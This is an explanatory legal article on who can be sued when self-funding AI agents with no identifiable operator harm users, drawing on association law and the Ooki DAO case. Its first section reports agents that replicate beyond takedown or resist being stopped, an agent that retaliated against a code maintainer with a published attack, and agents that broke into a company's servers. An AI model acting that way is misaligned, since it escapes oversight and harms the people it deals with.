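# Liability for harms from services operated by no identifiable human

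## Services run by AI agents without a known operator, and what an injured user needs in order to sue

Liability for services that no identifiable human operates is unsettled in private law and AI governance. The issue has arisen because AI agents can now do most of what a small online business does, such as finding and answering customers, taking payment and buying what the work requires. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. When an agent loses a customer's savings or gives advice that makes them ill, the customer would ordinarily seek compensation by suing whoever runs the business, usually a company with a name and address. This is difficult when nobody knows who started the agent, or when that person is known but no court can reach them.

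The law may treat the parties involved with an agent differently. The operator starts the agent, sets its task and can change or stop it. A model developer trains the AI model, and an agent-software developer writes the program that turns the model's output into actions. A funder supplies money to start the agent or keep it running. Funders include anyone who buys the agent's tokens (tradable digital units that a project sells to raise money). The host is the company or network that rents out the computers the agent runs on. An agent is untraceable when an injured person cannot, in practice, connect its acts to any person or company they could sue.

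### How an agent can run a service alone

Four parts are enough for an AI agent to run a service: a model, the software around it, a wallet and a rented computer. The model by itself only produces output, mostly text. The software gives the model current information (a customer's message, the balance, the result of the last step), treats its reply as an instruction, carries out the instruction through tools such as a web browser or a payment program, and repeats the process. The wallet, which holds the money, is normally a cryptocurrency wallet. This is in effect a secret key that controls funds on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Whoever has the key can spend the funds without a bank checking their identity. The rented computer runs all of this, and some hosts accept cryptocurrency as payment.

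Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how these parts could form a loop that needs no person. The agent sells something, such as freelance work or automated trading, and the payment goes into its wallet. From the wallet it pays for the model, the tools and the servers, and keeps a reserve against bad weeks. If enough is left over, it can rent a further machine and start a copy of itself there. The loop sustains itself when

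$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

where R is revenue over some period, a week say, and the left-hand side is its expected value. On the right are the costs over the same period: M for running the model ("inference"), T for outside tools, S for rented servers, F for transaction fees, and W for work that goes wrong and needs doing again. An agent that meets the condition needs no sponsor. One that misses it runs until the money is gone.

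Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence. At level 1, a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by closing an account. A level 2 agent holds its own money and breaks even, but it runs on one host's machine, and the host can shut it off even if it can pay its bills. A level 3 agent copies itself to new machines faster than anyone takes the copies down, and a level 4 agent also rewrites its own strategies and code as markets and platforms change. AI models have copied themselves between machines in tests, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, though outside experts considered criminals with AI tools a more pressing concern than runaway models.

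A claimant's chance of finding a defendant depends a good deal on where the profits go. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues sketch, all copies of an agent share a wallet with the person who launched them. In another, each copy keeps its own wallet and pays that person part of its surplus. Both leave payments that an investigator might trace to someone who benefits. In a third, each copy keeps its own wallet and sends nothing back, so there are no such payments to trace. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that profit the launcher to come first, which would make defendants somewhat easier to find.

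### What Automaton has done so far

A working attempt at such a system is Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source agent software from February 2026. Its makers claim that no earlier AI could cover its own costs, copy itself and improve itself with nobody in charge. On its first run, the software creates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain, obtains its own access key for computing services, and asks for a name, a "genesis prompt" containing the agent's task, and an address for its creator. Conway Research also rents out the servers as Conway Cloud and advertises that nobody has to set up a human account. As its balance falls, the agent moves to a cheaper model, slows down and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can start a child agent on another server, with its own wallet and prompt.

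The design has some safeguards. Fixed rules forbid the agent from harming, defrauding or spamming anyone. The software logs every change the agent makes to its own code, and the creator has a right to inspect the log. Each agent also enters itself in a public register on a blockchain, but the register identifies a wallet, which may not be traceable to a person.

Evidence of Automaton's earnings is sparse compared with its description. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, a programmer writing as vmxd reviewed the code and found the wallet, the planning system and the controls on self-modification well built. The post also reports one user's figures from a 14-day run: 276 completed goals, $39.26 spent on inference, and no income. The agent had written proposals that nobody wanted and drafted approaches to customers who did not exist. This was a single run, and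 better instructions might have produced a better result. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, is written in the voice of an agent that had been on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and paid for its computing in a digital currency. Running for that long shows that the payment system works, but an agent can stay switched on using money it was given.

Agents on other software have done little better. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, gives the accounts of an agent whose only income in that period came from one small programming job. Qu and colleagues concede the point, citing an October 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which the best agents completed about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. That figure is old for this field. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticized Automaton for a different reason. ForkLog reported him as saying that such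 agents were "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people", and that the danger would grow as AI became more powerful.

Paying customers do exist, however. In September 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reported on iLands, a platform where users create agents that email strangers to offer services for a fee and spend the proceeds on their own running costs. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes accepting one of these offers, paying through a card-payment link the agent sent, and receiving an article. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* lists 77,508 active agents on 23 October. Most of them earned too little to cover their running costs. In a statement that the journalist Smith (2026) reposted, the founder, Kaixin Tang, said that new agents start with credit worth roughly $3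 to $10, that an average agent spends about 23 cents a day, and that the company still covers much of the cost. At that rate, the starting credit alone lasts between two and six weeks.

The legal problem remains even if agents earn little, because an agent can run without an operator on somebody else's money. The Automaton user's agent cost about $2.80 a day, so a wallet holding $50,000 would fund it for nearly 49 years. At samiopenlife's budget of $30 a day, the same wallet would last four and a half years. A busy service with real customers would cost more than either. Still, an agent can harm strangers long before it earns enough to cover its costs, and anyone willing to fund a wallet and walk away can already create such an agent.

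### How the link to a person breaks

Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls agents "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace their actions to an accountable person or institution, and lists several ways this happens. Some people deliberately release untethered agents. According to Pearson, platforms already let anyone create an agent that keeps no activity logs, has no off switch and duplicates itself when someone tries to stop it. Qu and colleagues expect some of these releases to be non-profit-seeking experiments in the spirit of early Bitcoin, whose inventor has never come forward under a real name.

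Other operators keep control of their agents but hide their own identity. The clearest case so far began when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded by publishing an attack on Shambaugh by name, which Shambaugh described in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February 2026 and called the episode a social experiment. According to the operator's account, reported by The Decoder, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, had separate accounts, and rotated among models from several providers. That set-up spreads any records across several companies. Shambaugh received an apology but would still have had no defendant to name in a lawsuit.

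An owner's death, like concealment, can leave an injured user with no one to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that pays its own server costs and causes harm years after its owner has died. A dead person's estate can usually be held liable for what that person did in life, but by the time this agent causes harm, the heirs may have spent the estate long ago and may never have heard of the agent.

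Sometimes a claimant knows who the operator is but still cannot recover damages. Pearson gives the example of an operator in North Korea, against whom a claimant elsewhere might win a judgment and never enforce it. The result is much the same when the service's registered owner is a shell company in the claimant's own country, because the claimant can sue the company but it has no assets.

Long chains of agents obscure the link between a service and the person behind it, even when nobody intends this. One agent hires or creates a second, which creates a third, perhaps on another host and with a model that a stranger has retrained or merged with another. Srinivasan (2026) observes that most discussion of AI liability assumes a short chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. In a chain of twenty agents, the person at the top may not know that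 the last agent exists.

Whether an agent's operator can be found depends partly on how much someone will pay for the search. Blockchain payments are public and hosts keep records, so a determined investigator with court orders might identify an operator like Rathbun's, but nobody will fund that search to recover $2,000.

An agent that disobeys its operator poses a different problem from one with no known operator. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face had an obvious company to sue, as Pearson remarks. The iLands emails are a milder example. Tang told one recipient that the company had found no instruction from the platform and no human direction behind them, but there was still a founder to complain to, and the company added an unsubscribe link. A court can consider whether an operator should answer for conduct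 nobody ordered only if there is a known operator to sue. The Rathbun case involved both problems, because the operator was hidden and also denied having commissioned the attack or read it before it appeared.

### What a claimant needs

An injured user can recover money through a court only if there is a defendant with legal personality, a way to serve papers on that defendant, a rule that makes the defendant liable, proof of causation, and assets to collect.

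Legal personality is the capacity to own property, owe duties, sue and be sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that AI systems lack it, though they act with a high degree of independence. Legislators and judges could change that, and the law has an old precedent for treating a thing as a defendant. When a ship does damage and its owner is abroad or behind a string of companies, a court can arrest the ship, hear the claim against the vessel itself and have it sold to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. The comparison works well for naming a defendant but less well for seizure, because an officer can board a ship in a harbour, while an agent may have copies with several hosts and money that can be moved only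 with a key no official holds.

Serving papers means giving the defendant formal notice of the claim so that they can contest it. Leibo and colleagues use the term "addressability" for a related requirement, that others be able to identify an entity, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. Companies meet this requirement by having a registered office. An agent may have a website, a chat window and a wallet address, but a message to any of them may reach no human. Courts permit unusual methods of service when ordinary ones fail, but they generally want some reason to believe the notice will arrive.

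The injured user also needs a legal rule that supports the claim, and existing law offers several. A claimant may rely on breach of contract, on negligence (carelessness), or on strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products, is often strict. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, looks for a clear causal link between human intent and the outcome. That is too strong, since a careless driver can be liable without intending any harm. But negligence does require a person who should have taken more care, and an agent may act in ways that no individual programmed or foresaw.

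Legal scholars have worked on ways to attribute an AI agent's conduct to people without making the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay, whose paper the law firm Jones Walker summarises, distinguish an entity's status from attribution, which means assigning its acts to someone, and argue that attribution "can operate without status". American contract law already works this way. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) quotes a statute under which an "electronic agent" can form a binding contract if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Judges have to decide when an action meets that test. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes a defence but doesn't help an injured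 user find someone to sue. If no rule makes anyone liable, the Law Commission of England and Wales calls the result a liability gap.

Besides showing that an agent gave bad advice, a claimant must also show that a particular defendant's conduct led to it. The fault may lie in the model's training, the surrounding software, the operator's instructions, or a change the agent made to itself. Qu and colleagues note that as an agent produces offspring and alters its own workings, its behaviour may drift far from the original design, and the harm becomes harder to trace to any author. A log of changes like Automaton's would help a great deal, but by default that log is stored on the machine that runs the agent. The claimant would therefore need the host's cooperation before payment for the machine runs out, after which the log may be lost.

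Lastly, the defendant must have assets that the user can collect. Lawyers call a defendant with too little to pay a judgment "judgment-proof", and an agent can become judgment-proof in seconds by spending or moving its funds.

### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. An unknown person uses an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and open-source agent software to start an agent that books travel and gives health advice. The agent runs on rented computers and has a wallet that starts with $50,000. The unknown person contributes $10,000, and five people contribute the other $40,000 by buying the agent's tokens for $8,000 each. The service works for a while, but then 300 users lose $2,000 each in prepaid bookings, and wrong advice about the dose of a medicine injures another user, at a cost of $400,000. The losses total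 $1,000,000, and the wallet holds $80,000.

If the users could reach the wallet and shared it in proportion to their losses, each would recover eight cents on the dollar. A traveller would get $160 and the injured user $32,000, leaving $920,000 unpaid. If the unknown person and all five token buyers also paid in their original stakes a second time, the fund would rise to $130,000, or 13% of the total loss. These users would therefore recover very little under a rule that limits funders' liability to what they put in.

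The break-even condition includes revenue but not what the agent owes. An agent that collects $600,000 in prepayments for future trips therefore looks self-sustaining, and it can keep paying for its servers with its customers' money until the customers want to travel.

The claim is weak under the five requirements from the start. The agent has no legal personality. The users can write to its website, but they have no reason to think that the person who started it reads the messages. The travellers can easily prove that they paid and got nothing, but the injured user faces a dispute over whether the model, the software or the instructions produced the wrong dose. The key to the wallet holding the $80,000 is probably on the rented machine, so the host may be the only known company that could in practice reach the money.

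The users might be able to find some of the people connected to the agent. The model developer is probably a company with a public name, but the developers of the agent software may be known only by user names on a code-sharing site. The host has a customer account and payment records, and the token buyers have left traces on the blockchain. The example leaves open whether the tokens give their buyers a vote over the agent or only the hope of a profit, because some of the rules under which a court might make the buyers pay depend on that.

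## Clubs and trade unions: how courts came to hold groups without legal personality liable

Long before AI agents existed, clubs and trade unions could hold money and injure strangers without having legal personality. Lawyers call such a group an unincorporated association, meaning two or more people who agree to join for a common purpose without forming a company. Under the common law, which judges build up case by case, the group did not exist apart from its members, so an injured person had to sue the members by name and collect from each of them. An injured person could manage this with a dining club of a dozen people, but had no realistic chance with a union of many thousands.

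Judges and legislators have since loosened the rule, and in doing so have dealt with three easily confused questions: whether a claimant can sue the group in its own name, whether the group is liable for what a particular person did, and whether damages come from the group's property or the members'. A claimant can succeed on one of these questions and still recover nothing.

### The union cases

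In August 1900, workers on the Taff Vale Railway in South Wales went on strike after the company punished a man who kept asking for a pay rise. The company brought in replacements, and strikers greased the rails and uncoupled carriages. Of the 1,200 strikers, 800 had broken their contracts, according to The Spectator (1902). The railway sued their union, the Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants, whose lawyers replied that it was not a corporation and could not be sued as one.

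The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the railway in July 1901. The Spectator's *The Liabilities of Trade-Unions* (1901) quoted with approval Lord Halsbury's reasoning that Parliament had created something able to own property, employ staff and harm others, and must have meant people to be able to sue it. This union had registered under a statute, so it had an official name and an office. Lord Macnaghten thought people should be able to sue an unregistered group too. He gave the example of a large unregistered co-operative whose factory poisoned a stream, and thought it absurd that the neighbours could sue only the individual workers responsible. He thought they could sue the co-operative's managers as representatives of everyone else in it.

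Lord Lindley said the railway could enforce a money judgment only against the union's property, and might have to sue the trustees who held it. Damages were £23,000 and costs were £19,000, according to the encyclopedia entry *Taff Vale Case*. Parliament restored unions' immunity in the Trade Disputes Act 1906. But the Act protected unions in labour disputes, and courts could still apply Lord Halsbury's reasoning to other groups.

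The US Supreme Court cited Taff Vale in *United Mine Workers v. Coronado Coal* (1922), which involved a much larger union. In 1914 Franklin Bache, who managed a group of coal mines in Arkansas, had switched to non-union labour. Union miners beat the guards and shut the main mine in April. In July an armed crowd destroyed it with fire and dynamite, and a gunman murdered two of Bache's employees. The companies' receiver (a court-appointed manager) sued the national union, its District 21, 27 local branches and 65 individuals. A jury awarded $200,000, which the trial judge tripled under antitrust law.

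Chief Justice Taft held that the claimants could sue the national union, the district and the branches by name, serve papers on their principal officers, and collect from their strike funds. Making injured people sue each of 400,000 members would, he wrote, "leave them remediless". He described suing the union by name as a procedural matter, because members who took part in an unlawful act had always been liable for it.

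The national union nevertheless won its appeal. Its constitution let districts call local strikes on their own responsibility, and the national board had neither approved this one nor paid for it. The union's president had described the April riot to the board with obvious sympathy, but Taft did not count that as ratification, which means adopting someone else's act as one's own after the event. He also held that the board's power to discipline the district did not create a duty to supervise the strike. District 21's officers had bought rifles and led the attack, but the court overturned the judgment against the district too, because the claimants had not proved a conspiracy against interstate commerce, as the antitrust claim required. In a second ruling, the Supreme Court found against the district on new evidence. The parties settled in 1927 and the union paid $27,500, according to the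 Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Coronado Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers of America*. The settlement came 13 years after the mine burned, and the payment was less than 5% of the tripled award.

The part about the national board is most relevant to people who hold tokens in an AI agent. A token holder who could have voted to switch the agent off but did nothing is in much the same position as the board. Voting to keep paying for the agent after reports of harm would look more like ratification, at least if the holder knew the facts.

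The New York Court of Appeals kept the old rule in *Martin v. Curran* (1951). The president of a ship officers' union sued for libel over articles in *The Pilot*, the weekly paper of the rival National Maritime Union. A state statute let claimants sue an association through its president or treasurer, but only on a claim they could have brought "against all the associates". The majority read this literally and required the claimant to show that every member had authorised or ratified the libel. Nobody could show that for a national union, so the claim against the officers as the union's representatives failed, but the claim against them personally went ahead.

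The New York Court of Appeals split four to three. Judge Conway, dissenting, pointed out that a newspaper's owner had long been liable for whatever the paper printed, whether or not the owner knew of it, and saw no reason to treat a group of owners differently. The majority did not really defend the result. Judge Desmond wrote that the legislature had set the rule "for better or worse, wisely or otherwise", and that only the legislature could change it.

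It has not done so. The same court upheld the rule in 2014, again over a dissent, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *A Union Is Not an Entity Separate from Its Members*. An appeal court applied it to a Masonic lodge in *Bidnick v Grand Lodge of Free & Accepted Masons* (2018). The rule does not bar every claim. The New York Appellate Digest reports that the expelled Mason's contract claim against the association survived, along with a defamation claim against individuals. For most injured outsiders, though, the practical course in New York is to find the person who did the harm.

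### The Christian Brothers and members' own money

English judges have gone furthest towards treating an association as if it were a company. The UK Supreme Court's *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012) concerned 170 men who alleged that they were abused as boys at St William's, a residential school in Yorkshire, between 1958 and 1992. Many of the alleged abusers belonged to the Institute of the Brothers of the Christian Schools, a Catholic teaching order organised as an unincorporated association. A separate body managed the school and employed the brothers. The claimants, evidently unsure whom to sue, named 35 defendants and proceeded against 13.

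The case concerned vicarious liability, under which one party is liable for another's wrong without being at fault, as an employer is for an employee's. The judges unanimously held that the Institute shared this liability with the school's managers. The Institute had a hierarchy like a company's, it sent the brothers out to teach, teaching was its whole purpose, and its rules governed how they behaved in the classroom. The brothers had taken vows instead of signing employment contracts, and they handed over their earnings instead of receiving wages. Lord Phillips thought these differences made their relationship with the Institute closer than employment.

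Lord Phillips noted that the brothers had taken vows of poverty, so a judgment against them personally was worth nothing. He thought "access to the funds held by the trusts, or to insurance" would probably matter in the end. He therefore approached the case as if the Institute were a corporate body with assets of its own. The Institute's lawyers did not contest this, so the judgment is a rather weak authority on how brothers spread around the world can be liable as a group.

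Brown (2023) points out in *Vicarious liability in amateur sport* that in strict law the members are liable, because English law still does not recognise the group as a person. Their liability is joint and several, so any member may have to pay the whole loss and then try to recover shares from the others. This does little harm to members of a religious order with well-funded trusts, but it can be serious for members of a small club. Brown gives the example of a Welsh rugby club's treasurer, who had to put up his house as security to meet an £85,000 award for unfair dismissal. Brown prefers the approach of the Irish Supreme Court, where one judge doubted that voluntary association alone creates a close enough relationship for vicarious liability.

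Vicarious liability is also hard to apply to an AI agent. It makes one person liable for another's wrong, and an agent without legal personality cannot commit a legal wrong. Users harmed by an agent would need to find a human at fault within the group, such as a token buyer who wrote the dosing instructions, or persuade a court to treat the agent as an employee.

### California's statute

California's legislators answered each of the three questions separately. Section 18035 of the state's Corporations Code, reprinted in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, defines an association as at least two people who have agreed to pursue a shared "lawful purpose", whether or not they seek a profit. Anyone can sue such a group as an entity. The California Law Revision Commission, which drafted the modern rules, proposed stating explicitly that even the group's own members can. The law firm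 Epsten's *Corp. Code §18250. Liability of Unincorporated Association* lists a section on the association's own liability and another on serving papers when nobody can find its agent for service, who accepts papers on its behalf. The second section would help people suing a group that exists only online.

A claimant can enforce a money judgment against the association "only against the property of the association", under the section in Epsten's *Corp. Code §18260. Enforcing Money Judgment Against Unincorporated Association*. If the association is a nonprofit, membership alone also does not make members liable for its debts, a rule still in force according to Micheli (2026), in *Liability of Nonprofit Associations*. A member can still be liable for a tort on other grounds, and the California Law Revision Commission deliberately left the statute's list of those grounds open.

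Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 18610* sets separate conditions for holding members liable for contracts. A member is liable, for example, after accepting personal responsibility in a signed document or approving the particular contract in writing. A member who knowingly benefits from the contract is also liable, but only up to the value of the benefit. A recorded vote for one specific deal might count as written approval, but buying a token almost certainly would not.

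Suppose a club of 5,000 people publishes a libel that its paid editor wrote. In California the victim can sue the club and collect from its bank account, while members who had nothing to do with the article keep their savings. In New York the victim must show that all 5,000 members approved the libel, so the victim will probably sue the editor instead and can collect only what the editor is able to pay.

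California's protections for members cover only nonprofits, and the whole set of rules excludes partnerships (Justia, *2005 California Corporations Code Sections 18055-18070*, 2005). This leaves a large gap for commercial services, because people who run a business for profit as co-owners may be partners, who are personally liable for its debts.

### The two-person requirement

Every version of the doctrine requires an agreement between at least two people. The Court of Appeal gave the strictest account of that agreement in *Conservative and Unionist Central Office v Burrell* (1981), an English tax dispute over the Conservative Party's investment income. Lord Justice Lawton defined an association as two or more persons bound together for common purposes, "not being business purposes", by mutual undertakings. The association also needed rules on who controlled it and its funds, and the bond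 between its members had to be contractual.

The Conservative Party failed the test. Members of its local associations had agreed to join a National Union, but they had no contract with the party's members of Parliament, and nobody could identify an occasion when everyone had agreed to form a single body. The tax authority argued that the party must be an association because it held donations, which only an association could lawfully do. The judges disagreed. Lord Justice Brightman explained that a donor gives the treasurer a mandate, or authority, to spend the money on stated purposes. Once the treasurer has mixed it with other donations, the donor cannot ask for it back but can go to court to stop its misuse.

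Lawton wrote this definition for a tax statute, but a judge later applied it to an ordinary club in *Hunt & Anor v McLaren & Ors* (The National Archives). The threshold for being an unincorporated association can be low in practice. Brown cites a judge's remark that a village football team with no constitution and a changing set of players is one.

The five token buyers in the invented example could be bound by an agreement even if they have never spoken to one another. Most members of the National Union were strangers too, and joining a local association was enough to link them. A court would ask whether each buyer had accepted rules that also bound the others. If the tokens carry votes on the agent's spending and instructions under published rules, the court could find the agreement in those rules, much as a federal court did with voting token holders in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*.

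If the tokens carry only the hope of a profit, each buyer has a separate bargain with the seller and more closely resembles a Conservative donor. California law leads to a similar result. Owning something together does not by itself create an association. If a group's rules do not define membership, the default in Epsten's *Corp. Code §18015. Member* is that a member is someone with a right to help choose the managers or develop policy.

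Even if a court finds that the buyers are an association, the users may not recover much. In California they could collect the $80,000 in the wallet, the same eight cents on the dollar as before, but would need another legal ground to reach the buyers' own assets. Even the $80,000 could be harder to collect than the union's money was in *Coronado*, where the claimants had its Arkansas funds frozen early in the case, because no treasurer or bank controls the agent's wallet. In New York the users would have to prove that every member of the group had approved the dosing advice, which probably none of them ever saw.

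Under English joint and several liability, a buyer could owe much more. Someone who put in $8,000 might owe the $920,000 that the wallet cannot cover, or 115 times the original stake. But a paid travel service is a business, so Lawton's definition would exclude it and an English court would probably apply partnership law.

Without the token buyers, the doctrine does not apply. One unknown person who starts an agent is not a group, and if that person dies, the agent has no members at all. A claimant in California might argue that the agent counts as a second person, since the definition in Justia's *2007 California Corporations Code Chapter 1. Definitions* (2007) ends with "any other entity". The argument is weak because everything else on that list is a human being, a government or an organisation that people set up, and a program without legal personality has no recognised way to consent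 on its own behalf. Copies of the agent on other servers would face the same objection. Even if a judge accepted the argument, the claimant could still reach only the wallet while the human stayed hidden.

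## CFTC v. Ooki DAO: suing and penalising a trading protocol with no named operator

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices US markets in futures and similar bets on prices, used the law of associations to sue Ooki DAO over a cryptocurrency trading platform. The platform had no named operator, no office and nobody authorised to accept legal papers. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that runs a project through programs on a blockchain and votes by people who hold its tokens. Tokens that carry a vote are called governance tokens. The CFTC won in June 2023, but nobody had appeared in court for the DAO.

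### How a company became a DAO

From June 2019, bZeroX, a company owned by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran the bZx Protocol, a set of programs on Ethereum that let people bet on prices with borrowed money. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* gives the example of a trader who expects ether, Ethereum's own currency, to rise against DAI, a token pegged to the dollar. The trader deposits ether as collateral. The programs borrow DAI from a pool funded by other users, exchange it for more ether, lock that ether up and send the trader a token representing a bet that pays five times any rise in ether's price. If the price falls, the programs keep enough of the collateral to cover the loss.

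By its own figures, bZeroX collected about $550,000 in fees up to August 2021. US law requires this kind of trading with the general public to take place on a registered exchange, and firms that take the orders must check their customers' identities. bZeroX never registered, and its website advertised the lack of identity checks.

Bean and Kistner controlled the protocol with "administrator keys", which let them rewrite the programs, pause trading and direct the funds the protocol held. They had paused trading several times after reported thefts. On 23 August 2021 they handed the keys to a DAO, which renamed itself Ooki DAO that December. Kistner told users on a public call that the change would make the project "future-proof". He said that if regulators demanded compliance, the founders could do nothing, because "we've given it all to the community".

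The business then continued much as before. A token holder would raise a proposal in an online forum, test support with a non-binding "snapshot" vote, and then call a binding vote on the blockchain. The day after the handover, Bean and Kistner proposed a spending plan covering marketing, development and legal costs. The holders approved it and released money from the treasury, where the protocol's fees accumulated. They later voted to compensate members who had lost funds in a theft.

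On 22 September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders for $250,000 and filed a lawsuit naming only the DAO (CFTC, 2022). In the settlement, the CFTC found, among other things, that the founders were liable for the DAO's violations as members who had voted their tokens. The founders neither admitted nor denied the findings, although the judge in the DAO's case later wrote that they had admitted breaking the law.

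### Serving papers through a chat box

The CFTC could find no officer or address for Ooki DAO, so it sent the summons and complaint through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in the online forum. The one-page *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service* (Orrick, 2022) approved this method of service on 3 October.

Four groups then filed briefs as amici curiae, outsiders who offer a court their arguments: LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers; the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group; and Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, two investors in cryptocurrency projects. They argued that a chat message was unlikely to reach the people who might have to pay, and that the CFTC should have served individual token holders. They said it could also have sued unnamed "Doe" defendants and asked the court to help identify them. The judge treated the briefs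 as requests to reconsider the order.

In reply, the CFTC's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) set out evidence that the DAO had received the papers. Five days after the suit began, someone started a forum discussion called "Future of Ooki DAO" about how to respond. The DAO's official Twitter account publicised it the next day, and a snapshot vote on the options followed on 10 October. The CFTC also counted at least 49 messages about the complaint on the DAO's Telegram channel.

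At a hearing in December, the CFTC's lawyers told the judge that they knew of token holders in the United States. According to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022), the judge replied that this was new information and that the CFTC had never explained why it had not served the two it knew. Eleven weeks earlier, the CFTC's settlement order had described these two men, Bean and Kistner, as members of the DAO. The judge ordered the CFTC to serve them both, and it did.

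On 20 December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) found that the CFTC had served Ooki DAO. California's fallback rule for an association with no agent to accept papers requires the claimant to deliver them to a member and mail a copy to the association's last known address. Ooki existed only online and had never had an address, so the judge instead used a general provision that allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". He relied on a 2002 appeal ruling that permitted service by email on a foreign business that had made email its only means of contact. He also thought a post in Ooki's own forum was more likely to reach it than a newspaper notice, which courts accept as a last resort.

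People harmed by an AI agent could copy this method, but they might struggle to produce the same evidence that people knew about the lawsuit. Ooki's users argued about the lawsuit publicly on its forum. An AI agent may answer its own chat window, so a fluent reply to a summons would not show that a human had read it. If the agent's token buyers have a forum or group chat, a notice there would be much closer to what the judge approved.

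### Whether the token holders were an association

The amici also argued that the CFTC had no one to serve, because a DAO is a technology and suing it is like suing the internet. The judge looked at who held the administrator keys. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for using the keys to run the protocol, so it could also sue the group that had taken them over.

The judge then applied California's definition of an association. The amici disputed that the members had consented and that they shared a lawful purpose. Paradigm argued that there seemed to be no consent, because different people voted on different questions at different times. The judge answered that the test concerns how people joined. He reasoned that the founders had willingly handed over power, and that anyone who did not want a share of that power could sell their tokens or give them away. Holders who voted against a proposal,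 or did not vote on it, had therefore still agreed to take part in governing the DAO.

Andreessen Horowitz cited California decisions that street gangs are not associations because they do not form for a lawful purpose. The judge found the comparison unhelpful, because running an exchange is lawful if the operator follows the rules, and the CFTC had not alleged that Ooki existed in order to break them. An AI agent that books travel would easily pass this test, but one built to run scams might not. Oddly, the test could therefore make the worst services harder to sue under state law. The federal definition, which the judge thought Ooki also met, does not require a lawful purpose.

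California courts also require the group to act under a common name in circumstances where fairness calls for treating it as a legal entity. Here the judge observed that the protocol was allegedly operating in breach of federal law and that "someone must be responsible". Users of an untraceable agent could make the same fairness argument, but they would first have to show that a group of people existed.

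The CFTC included in that group only holders who had voted. The judge accepted this as a description of whom it was suing, but remarked that holders who never voted also seemed to "comprise the DAO", because the complaint contained no reason to hold a token except to be able to vote. Many people buy tokens to resell at a profit, but the amici did not offer that reason or any other. In the invented example, a buyer who never votes would belong to the association only under the judge's definition. Neither definition clearly covers a buyer whose token carries no vote.

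The CFTC's lawyers also quoted Andreessen Horowitz's own published advice to counter the firm's arguments. The firm had written that a DAO without a legal entity has no protection from liability, and that the law treats people in even a "tenuous business relationship" as a general partnership.

### The default judgment

Ooki DAO never answered the complaint. When a defendant does not respond, an American court can generally accept the claimant's factual allegations about liability as true and decide whether they amount to a violation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did so in its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* of 8 June 2023.

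The Commodity Exchange Act makes any "person" who breaks its rules liable, and its definition of a person includes associations. The judge had already found that Ooki was an unincorporated association, so it could be liable. He found three violations: offering leveraged trades to the public outside a registered exchange, taking customers' orders without registering as a broker, and failing to check customers' identities. The penalty was $214,514 for each, or $643,542 in all.

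The judge also had to decide whether an American court had power over a group whose members were spread across the internet. This Act required only that Ooki have sufficient contacts with the United States as a whole. The protocol was open to American users, token holders had voted while in the country, and the CFTC produced evidence that Bean and Kistner had acted for the DAO from the United States. A claimant who does not know who started an agent would lack such evidence about its founders and would have to rely mainly on the agent's dealings with local customers.

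In its *Judgment* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently barred Ooki from offering such trades, trading in these markets itself and registering with the CFTC. The court also ordered Ooki to take down every web page offering leveraged trading to Americans, including those at ooki.com.

The judge's order also covered outside companies, because a defendant that had ignored the lawsuit might well ignore the order too. Once it has actual notice of the judgment, any company in the United States that provides web hosting or domain registration for Ooki's sites must remove the pages within its control, preserve documents about the website, and tell the CFTC about any other site run for Ooki. The amici opposed removing the website, but the judge thought removal might be the only way to give the injunction any effect.

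Removing the protocol's website would not remove its programs, which were on Ethereum, where a web host cannot delete them. People with some technical skill can often use such programs directly. The judgment did not specifically order anyone to disable them, and it is unclear whether people continued to trade through the protocol.

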